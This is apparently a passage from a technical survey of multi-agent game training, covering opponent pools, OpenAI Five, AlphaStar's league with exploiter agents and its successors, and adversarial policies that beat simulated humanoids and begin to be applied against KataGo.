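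In Colonel Blotto and a similar game called Differentiable Lotto, populations trained this way beat those from self-play, fictitious play and double oracle for a wide range of training budgets. However, the budgets did not include the computation needed to play every policy against every other, which grows with the square of the population size.

The method produces a population of specialists rather than one strong agent. This is an advantage if a program can pick the right specialist for each opponent or mix them unpredictably. But if every policy has a flaw that only one particular trick can exploit, the method may keep filling its opponent pool with tricks that are useless against other policies, even though it prevents cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

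### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of past opponents on programs that a language model wrote for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and can overwrite their own code or each other's. The goal is to make opponents execute an instruction that shuts them down. Some warriors scatter this instruction through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

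The method begins with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the program tests them in battles against the champions of earlier rounds. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share points, so eliminating an opponent leaves more for the rest. The best new warrior becomes the next champion, and older champions never change.

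Within a round, the search sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. A weak warrior of an unusual type can then become the starting point for a strong one. When the researchers removed this sorting, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

They first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Training against one fixed opponent mostly produced specialists. Of the human warriors, 96% could be beaten or tied by at least one new warrior, but a single new warrior beat or tied with only 28% of them on average.

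They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors, varying the number of past champions, K, that each new warrior had to face. With K = 10, there were 77% fewer cycles of three champions than with K = 1.

This supports the use of past opponents, but K = 1 may not be typical of training without history. Each round's search started with all earlier champions among its candidates, whatever the value of K. With K = 1, an old champion that happened to beat the latest one could therefore return easily, which may have made cycles more common.

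Kumar and colleagues also measured generality, the share of 317 human warriors that a new warrior could beat or tie with. The experiment did not use these human warriors to choose any champion after the first. Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1, where each new warrior faced only the last champion. The runs with K = 1 therefore gained general skill even though they produced more cycles. One of the best warriors in the experiment beat 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%.

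Kumar and colleagues also found that warriors from separate runs grew more alike in behaviour, measured by each warrior's scores against all the human warriors, but their code did not grow more similar. The runs arrived at similar performance through different programs, much as insects and mammals evolved eyes separately.

The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If it continued at the same rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Warriors also changed less from round to round within a run, but this is partly an effect of the method, because adding one new champion to a large group of opponents makes little difference. Convergence across separate runs is harder to explain this way. It suggests that Core War rewards some general style of play, though it doesn't show that this style is the best possible.

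A second experiment with language models had a similar result. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, had models improve Python programs for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three boats. Their method added each new champion to the opponent pool, gave more weight to the hardest opponent, and retested promising programs over more games. Its programs won 62% of games against five opponents not used in training, compared with 34% for the better of two methods with a fixed opponent pool. That fixed-pool method did slightly better against familiar opponents, winning 78% of games compared with 74% for the new method, so its programs had overfitted to those opponents.

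The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from past champions. When Li and colleagues stopped adding champions to the pool, the overall score fell from 0.52 to 0.45, but this was a single run and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing the extra test games lowered the score further, to 0.39. With only three games per opponent, the results often didn't show which candidate was better, so a larger pool is of limited use if those results are mostly noise.

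## OpenAI Five and self-play at very large scale

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team video game with professional players, through the kind of self-play with past opponents used earlier in simulated wrestling. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI trained a single line of agents, in which each version played against itself and its predecessors. It used no exploiters, which are agents trained only to find weaknesses in others. When OpenAI opened the system to the public a few days after the championship match, it won nearly every game, but one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row.

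### The game and its limits

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and computer-controlled fighters called creeps walk along them towards the enemy. Heroes collect gold, partly by killing creeps, and buy items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base.

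Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, and both teams act at once. Games with these features often contain strategy cycles, so one might expect a single line of agents to keep cycling through the same strategies.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways OpenAI simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to move the courier, a unit that delivers purchases. A neural network made the other decisions, about 20,000 per game for each hero.

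The reward also depended on more than winning or losing. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, but heroes also gained points for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, and lost a point for dying. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so rewards from the late stages would have dominated the total. To prevent this, all rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes. Destroying a barracks, for example, was worth 6 points at the start and about 2.2 after 20 minutes. The program then subtracted the other team's average reward, which made the total zero-sum.

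### How Five trained

Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were there to prevent forgetting.

The program did not choose older versions equally often. Each stored version i had a quality score qᵢ, and its probability of being the opponent, pᵢ, was proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten training iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. When the current agent lost to a stored version, that version's score stayed the same. When the current agent won, the score fell:

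qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of stored versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ makes the score of a rarely chosen version fall further with each defeat. On average, each score therefore falls in proportion to the agent's win rate against that version, regardless of how often the two play. Suppose the pool holds 100 versions with equal scores, and the agent always beats version A but wins only half its games against version B. After about 20,000 games against the pool, B is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as A.

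This method avoids the waste that hurt the humanoid sumo wrestlers when they trained against their whole history, because old versions that can no longer win soon drop out. An old version that still wins keeps its score while the others' scores fall, so the agent faces it more often. The method resembles fictitious play but lacks its guarantee, because OpenAI used the latest policy instead of the average policy.

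The program also varied the games. It drew both teams at random from the 17 heroes, which allows 4,900,896 match-ups. It changed the heroes' starting gold, speed and strength, and shuffled the items they bought. It varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, because early agents could not kill Roshan at full health and would have learned to avoid it permanently.

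As another variation, the developers began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. They did this because the agents had settled into moving along one lane as a group of five and fighting whoever they met, which gave up the resources in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues later tested this rule in short training runs and found that it made little difference.

Training lasted ten months, with computation running for about 180 days of that time. By the match against the world champions, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. This figure covers only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. OpenAI (2019) puts Five's experience at about 45,000 years of play. The developers changed the network or the game more than 20 times during training, carrying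 over the old weights each time instead of starting again.

### How its play changed

Early versions of Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources. If they gained an early advantage, they could win in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided fights, Five fell behind, could not recover, and lost games that often lasted over 45 minutes.

Later versions gave more of the team's resources to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still used group fights to press an advantage, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered gold. The final version moved heroes between lanes more often than people do and used consumable items and slow-recharging abilities sooner.

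This could be strategy escalation, since an opponent that avoids fights can exploit an agent that can only fight. But Berner and colleagues describe the change only in broad terms, based mostly on human players' comments. They do not report when each strategy appeared or what it defeated. In a Reddit question session hosted by the OpenAI developer nadipity during the public games, a colleague wrote that Five had learned to counter strategies it developed in training, but did not name any.

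Some of the changes also had causes other than opponents. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this rule produced Five's constant attacks, because the couriers kept bringing healing items to heroes who would otherwise have had to retreat. The detailed reward probably shaped Five's style too.

OpenAI's earlier bot, which played one-on-one Dota 2 in 2017, is a clearer example of escalation. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a version that lost a lot of health at the start of each game. The developers considered going back to an older version, then realised that the bot was luring its opponents into attacking too eagerly. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the lure. This escalation consisted of one strategy and one counter-strategy, so it was shorter than the six phases of hide-and-seek.

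### Results against people and a second agent

Five's TrueSkill rating rose throughout training, but most of the 83 agents used to calculate it came from Five's own history. Professional players were a more independent test:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
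| August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 0 | 1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI Five lost its game to the commentators after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before play began.

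Two wins cannot show whether a team would find a weakness with practice. Irpan (2019), a researcher who commented on the match, quotes the OG player N0tail as saying that his team would win very reliably if it could play 50 games. OpenAI tested this on a large scale by letting anyone play Five for four days. Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had started. Without those games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Results also varied widely between opponents. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came only after 459 games, but a single team accounted for ten of the 42 human wins.

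After the public games, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights using the final version of the game and network. After two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of training, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final Five. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 out of a possible 1. Five was still far from the best possible play, even though it had beaten the world champions. Rerun learned through its own self-play, so it was probably a better player in general and not a specialist in beating Five.

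### How people won

The 2017 bot was much easier to beat than its results against professionals suggested. It won 10–0 against Arteezy and 2–0 against the former world champion Dendi. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament play it by any means they liked. Dot Esports reports that non-professionals claimed all 50 prizes for beating it within a day. In more than 1,000 games, three methods worked:

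- A player attracted the enemy's creeps as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell to the player's own creeps.
- A player bought two items that made the hero faster than the bot's, used the speed for an early kill, and then needed only one more.
- A very skilled player hit the bot with three to five area attacks in quick succession at the start of the game.

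A few days earlier, the professional Pajkatt had beaten the bot by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot chose its purchases from a fixed list that did not include this one, so it had never met an opponent who used it. Self-play could not have discovered this counter, because copies of the bot can do only what its designers allow. OpenAI then added the purchase to the list.

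OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said Five had no weakness that was as easy to exploit, but it did have a strategic one. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team with ten straight wins played. Its players avoided group fights and spread out across the lanes to attack undefended buildings, a tactic called split-pushing. They killed Five's creeps before they reached the human base, because buildings are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are near. They also used invisibility to attack and escape, and bought items that damage buildings to destroy the ancient quickly once it was exposed.

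Brockman says in *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) that the teams that beat Five gradually built up resources and would "never engage Five in a fair fight". The scripted parts of Five gave them more weaknesses to exploit.

OG had tried some of the same tactics in its first game, including an invisible hero and killing creeps early. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, these worked until Five began to force group fights, which it kept winning. The tactics were therefore not enough on their own. The successful public team also refused to fight, and it could practise against an unchanging opponent because OpenAI had switched off Five's learning.

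The winning strategy was partly general, since split-pushing is a normal tactic against human teams, but it also depended on Five's poor handling of invisibility and slow defence of its ancient. Early versions of Five had lost to teams that avoided fights, and ten months of self-play had reduced this weakness without removing it, probably because Five usually played copies of itself that also tended to fight, so it got little practice against teams that didn't. An exploiter rewarded only for beating Five would have had an incentive to learn to avoid fights.

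### Why Five did so well without a league

OpenAI attributes Five's improvement mainly to scale. Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later, and OpenAI says the major change in between was eight times more training computation. The final version won 99.9% of games against the August version, though they played on a newer release of the game, which favoured the final version. The full 770 petaflop/s-days were not necessary, since Rerun became much stronger than Five with a fifth of that computation, although Rerun benefited from rules and settings that the developers had already worked out.

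The disc game shows that more computation alone does not stop an agent from cycling. The older opponents may have prevented cycling in OpenAI Five, but Berner and colleagues report no run without them, and none with a league like the one DeepMind was building for AlphaStar at the time. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, strong agents should need fewer opponents, but Five started with random weights and had to pass through the intermediate skill levels where cycles should be most common.

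Random heroes, items and starting conditions probably supplied some of the variety that a league gets from different agents. A trick that works with only one set of heroes is of little use when the heroes change from game to game. The best evidence comes from the one-against-one bot. OpenAI (2018) recalls that a human tester was beating it consistently until the developers increased the randomisation, and then began to lose. The bot was still vulnerable to the visitors' methods.

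The detailed reward gave the agents goals that depended less on their current opponent, since gold and destroyed buildings help against almost anyone. When OpenAI rewarded the one-against-one bot only for winning, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. In the five-against-five game, a small run with the same simple reward reached 155, well above a hand-written program's rating of 100. Self-play could therefore produce competent play without the extra rewards, but OpenAI did not test whether it could reach professional level that way.

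The 17-hero limit may have helped Five most with the weakness that people found. In a Reddit discussion that gwern started, one player argued that the pool left out the highly mobile heroes that suit split-pushing, the usual counter to Five's group attacks. Professional teams also had little reason to practise this reduced game.

OpenAI's results with more heroes are mixed. In short runs, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the researchers measured skill in games with five heroes. In a longer attempt with up to 25, Five's play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but not professional level before the match with OG. Neither experiment tested the full game, in which opponents could choose heroes to avoid Five's group fights.

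## AlphaStar's league and its exploiter agents

OpenAI Five played mostly against copies of itself, and one team of people found a weakness that those copies had rarely tested. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained in a league whose pool of opponents also included exploiter agents. In 2019 AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Small experiments suggest that the exploiters made its main agents stronger, and those agents rarely cycled. But the method depended heavily on human games, and people still found strategies that beat AlphaStar.

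### Why StarCraft II invites cycles

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, usually for two players. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players use workers to gather resources, then construct buildings, train an army and research new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games last about ten minutes. At each step AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and it receives the result of the game only after thousands of steps.

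Every type of unit has strengths and weaknesses. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the Protoss units Void Ray, Stalker and Immortal to rock, paper and scissors. Players see only the areas around their own units and buildings, so they often have to commit to an army before they know what the opponent is building. They can reduce this uncertainty by sending units to scout.

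Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units and then tries aircraft. It loses more often at first because it has not learned to control them, so the learning algorithm makes it build fewer aircraft, and it gets less practice with them. DeepMind calls this a vicious cycle, in which good strategies seem to get worse because the agent has abandoned them. Copies of the agent also stop building aircraft, so self-play no longer teaches it to defend against them.

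### Starting from human games

AlphaStar's agents began by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained one network for each race on 971,000 games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). These networks played better than 84% of ranked human players, and every agent in the league started from one of them.

Training also encouraged the agents to keep using human strategies. It penalized them when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents earned extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, measured by the player's first 20 units and buildings and by everything the player built.

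### Main agents and exploiters

The league had 12 learning agents. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The program regularly saved frozen copies of these agents, called players, and accumulated almost 900 in 44 days.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Everyone | The main agents | The whole league |
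| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of every kind, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents and, especially when it wins under 20% of games, their past versions | Past players of every kind |
| When it saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
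| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After one copy in four, on average |

The forgotten opponents are past versions of the main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters, the main agent uses that 15% of its games for self-play.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise. A friend who always attacks the same way may lose to most people, but still exposes a flaw the player needs to fix. The league deliberately produces narrow counters to train a more general agent.

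The resets made exploiters specialise. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had at most 22 hours to go from the imitation network to beating agents that might have trained for weeks. It had little time to improve its general play, but it might find one effective attack. Restarting afterwards gave it a chance to find a different one.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

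Fictitious self-play, which chooses past opponents with equal probability, wastes many games on players that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar used a variant called prioritised fictitious self-play. If w(B) is the agent's chance of beating player B, the probability of choosing B as the next opponent is

P(B) = f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C))

where the sum covers every candidate C, and f is a weighting function. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which gives more weight to opponents that beat the agent more often. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. The alternative was f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength and is the same formula as the variance of a win-or-lose result.

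Suppose the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing each by the total, 1.07, gives the shares in the third column:

| Agent's win rate | Equal choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The weights under x(1 − x) are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which give shares of 21%, 58% and 21%.

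The difference matters most for rare exploits. Suppose a main agent beats each of 99 past players 90% of the time but loses to one exploiter 90% of the time. If all opponents were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would face the exploiter in 1% of games, and ignoring it would barely lower the agent's average win rate. With (1 − x)² weighting, the agent would face the exploiter in 45% of games until it learned to beat it. The weighting therefore pushes the agent to improve its worst result instead of its average.

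An agent that mostly plays its hardest opponents may lose nearly every game and learn little. Struggling main agents, and main exploiters facing past players, therefore weighted each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of winning, to favor evenly matched games.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in smaller experiments, using only Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map. They stopped training after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the number each main agent trained for in the full league.

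| Agents in the league | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating by 284 points. Under the paper's two formulas for turning ratings into win rates, the stronger agent would win about 67% or 76% of games against the weaker one. The usual Elo formula would give 84%.

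Relative population performance rose more sharply, but it measures the whole league, including the exploiters, so part of the rise may come from having the exploiters available as players and not from better main agents. The ratings avoid this problem, but 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against league exploiters.

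A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents:

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, chosen equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column averages the lowest win rate over the course of training. Agents trained by self-play alone came within 21 rating points of those trained on the mixture but forgot much more. Training only against past players prevented most of the forgetting, but the agents improved far more slowly. The mixture had both advantages, which fits the sumo experiments, where agents often learned more from recent opponents than from very old ones. Even so, the 46% for self-play alone is close to even, so those agents did not usually lose badly to their past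 versions in these short runs.

Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters. Without it, the agent reached a rating of only 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network reached 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised this to 1,400, and rewarding human strategies raised it to 1,540. At this scale, competition improved strategies that people had already discovered but did not replace people as a source of strategies.

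### Signs of progress over 44 days

In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues found about 200 cycles of three Protoss main agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 such cycles that included at least one exploiter. Exploiters made up most of the players, so there were roughly 40 times as many possible groups of three with an exploiter as without one, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

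The team also calculated the equilibrium mixture of all the players at different times, and most of the weight was on recent players. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely overtaken it. If the league had been cycling, old players should have returned to the mixture.

To test the main agents against opponents outside the league, the researchers trained 17 validation agents to follow particular human strategies. The main agents beat a growing share of them over time. The caption of the graph showing this result, in both the preprint by Vinyals and colleagues and the published version, instead describes a growing share of validation agents that beat the main agents. The published graph's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten", and the main text also reports improvement, so the caption almost certainly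 reverses the two sides.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. It could also mean that the exploiters, which kept restarting from the same network, no longer had enough time to find the remaining weaknesses.

### Results against people

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest human league, with all three races.

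Because the service's matchmaking system chose the opponents, the test measured AlphaStar's strength against a range of players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure how well AlphaStar would do against one person who could study it over many games. OpenAI Five's public games had shown how much such study could matter.

The published recordings of AlphaStar's games show some weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues at the technology company Tencent report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack that uses defensive towers. They attribute this to poor scouting. The 17 validation strategies included a cannon rush, so either AlphaStar never learned to beat the validation agent that used it, or that agent used it less well than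 people did.

### TStarBot-X and the shortage of variety

Another Tencent team tried to reproduce the league with less computation. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes a league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg on one map. The agents kept improving, but they gradually stopped building other types of unit, and after five days they mainly built the same five. An earlier run of more than 20 days had a similar result.

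Part of the problem was that the exploiters trained too briefly. Training an exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days on the team's hardware. With less training, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. The choice of race may also have limited variety. Han and colleagues found only four types of fighting or support unit in AlphaStar's own Zerg-against-Zerg games with people.

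They responded by giving exploiters better starting points:

- Specific exploiters began with networks trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- Evolutionary exploiters continued from the earlier exploiter that did best against the main agent.
- Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continued from one that won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, so that it was a useful but not overwhelming opponent.

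The new league used a much wider range of units. It had no league exploiters, because these had been too weak to compete. Han and colleagues suspect that extra games against the main agent's own past would have been about as useful, but they did not test this. Their final agents won nine of ten games against two players from Master, the rank below Grandmaster.

Strong exploiters also caused a new problem by training the main agent into a narrow defence. For a time, it built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. One strong exploiter was using a wall followed by a fast air attack, and the main agent had learned to respond to every wall as if the same attack would follow.

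### Exploiters with assigned strategies

Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their reimplementation of AlphaStar, whose exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They suggest that searching freely for a counter becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. In their program, ROA-Star, they therefore assigned most exploiters a strategy from a set of 193 taken from human games.

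Some exploiters copied the main agent's current weights and practised one of its most successful strategies to find flaws in how the main agent controlled its units. Others started from the imitation network and learned a strategy that the main agent carried out poorly, to find gaps in its overall plans. ROA-Star also learned to predict what the opponent was building and earned a reward for scouting that improved the prediction.

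After ten days of training with equal computation, the researchers tested the main agents from ROA-Star and the reimplementation against every player from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar reimplementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |

The reimplementation won most of its games, but it almost always lost to at least one opponent. This comparison used one race and one map, and the original AlphaStar trained for longer with far more computation, so it may have been less vulnerable.

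Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated-play test that AlphaStar lacked. Three professionals each played 20 games against a version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days. They played in two sessions a week apart and could study recordings between games. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. The researchers conclude that none of the players found a strategy that continually beat it. But ROA-Star led all three early on and its win rate fell as they learned, so the two who drew must have won more than half of their later games. Twenty games were too few to show whether that trend would have continued.

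### Opponent pools in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects have adapted the varied opponent pool, often without exploiters that keep learning. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), racing agents face past versions of themselves 75% of the time and otherwise face opponents from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of those policies learned only to set fast lap times and ignore other racers. The league adds styles that self-play lacks, but its policies are fixed, so they cannot learn to exploit new weaknesses.

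*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies a similar idea to poker. Its agent trains against a league of strong players, many past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. The flawed players give it practice at exploiting common human mistakes, which strong opponents seldom make.

Prioritised fictitious self-play also appears in later work. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for preventing forgetting and avoiding opponents of unsuitable strength. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses it for 16 pairs of players, alongside 40 games against scripted programs, and keeps six other programs for testing.

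Some newer StarCraft systems use no league. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) improves language-model players through planning, self-correction and further training on examples. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write programs that play StarCraft II and improve them through experiments against the game's built-in opponents. In three sessions at the hardest level, where the built-in opponent cheats, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 test games.

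How well these programs played depended strongly on the opponent they practiced against. The best program developed against the hardest built-in opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Programs that the same model developed against the easier "Elite" opponent won at most one of six games against the hardest one. Built-in opponents are also a much easier test than Grandmaster players, since AlphaStar's Protoss imitation network beat the Elite opponent in 96% of games before league training began.

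Programs written by people remain a harder test. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models one hour to write a program to play the original StarCraft. The best model's programs won 7% of games against three of the strongest human-written ones. The best predictor of a model's overall score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest programs available. This may show that practising against strong opponents helps, but better models may also choose to practise more.

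## Narrow strategies that beat stronger agents

A program can beat nearly every opponent and still lose almost every game to one that has found its weak point. The best-documented case is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. Retraining KataGo made such attacks harder but did not stop them. One response is to aim training directly at a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The program DeepNash learned the board game Stratego this way, and a later program, Ataraxos, beat a four-time Stratego world champion 15–1 with four draws. Those results show great strength against people but do not measure exploitability.

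### Better player or narrow counter?

A player's ladder ranking reflects how well it does against the other players on the ladder, whereas its exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. OpenAI Five, for example, won 99% of its public games but lost ten in a row to one team.

A new agent that beats a strong one may be better at the game or may only have a narrow counter to that opponent, and its win rate against that opponent alone isn't enough to tell which. The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo implies an exploitability of about 0.94 or more, close to the 0.96 implied by Rerun's results against OpenAI Five. But Rerun was probably better at Dota in general, whereas the attacker is a poor Go player.

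Games against other opponents can show whether a player that beats the old champion is generally better or only a narrow counter to it. A generally better player should also beat most of the opponents the old champion beat, while a narrow counter will lose to many of them. These opponents should not all resemble the champion, because programs that learned in the same way may share its weakness.

### Humanoids that win lying down

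In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released. These agents, which Gleave and colleagues call victims, had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

The researchers froze the victim, which made it part of the attacker's environment, and then trained the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing. It could see the victim's actions but not its weights. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number the victims had needed (about eight hours on four processor cores). AlphaStar's main exploiters served a similar purpose, but these victims, unlike AlphaStar's main agents, could not learn from the attacks.

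The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure to cross the line as a win for the blocker, even if the blocker was on the ground. An ordinary blocker from Bansal and colleagues' collection won 47% of games against the runner. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

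To check whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner, the researchers also tested a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games, so the runner could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimised against it. In Kick and Defend, the penalty game, these two opponents won 30–50% of games, so the attacker's success there is less striking.

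To test how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's body with fixed values from a typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The ordinary blocker then won 78% of games, up from 47%, but the blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way.

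In Sumo, an attacker that fell over would lose immediately, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The researchers had also changed a rule, which may have raised the attacker's score. A wrestler who fell without being touched now lost, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted this as a draw.

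The attack was much less effective against the four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker can do more damage when it controls more of the victim's observations. A humanoid attacker's joints supply 24 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 15 for an ant. Ants are also harder to knock over, which could explain some of the difference.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its attacker. The attacker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to deal with the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents preserved more of that ability, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, somewhat more than before the extra training. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. These attackers used a different method, lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

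The figures for You Shall Not Pass come from a single trained runner, and none of these humanoids moved as well as a person. It was possible that much stronger agents would not have such weaknesses.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

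KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It learned mainly through self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Each step of that search is called a visit, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

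They used much the same approach as for the humanoids, with changes to suit Go:

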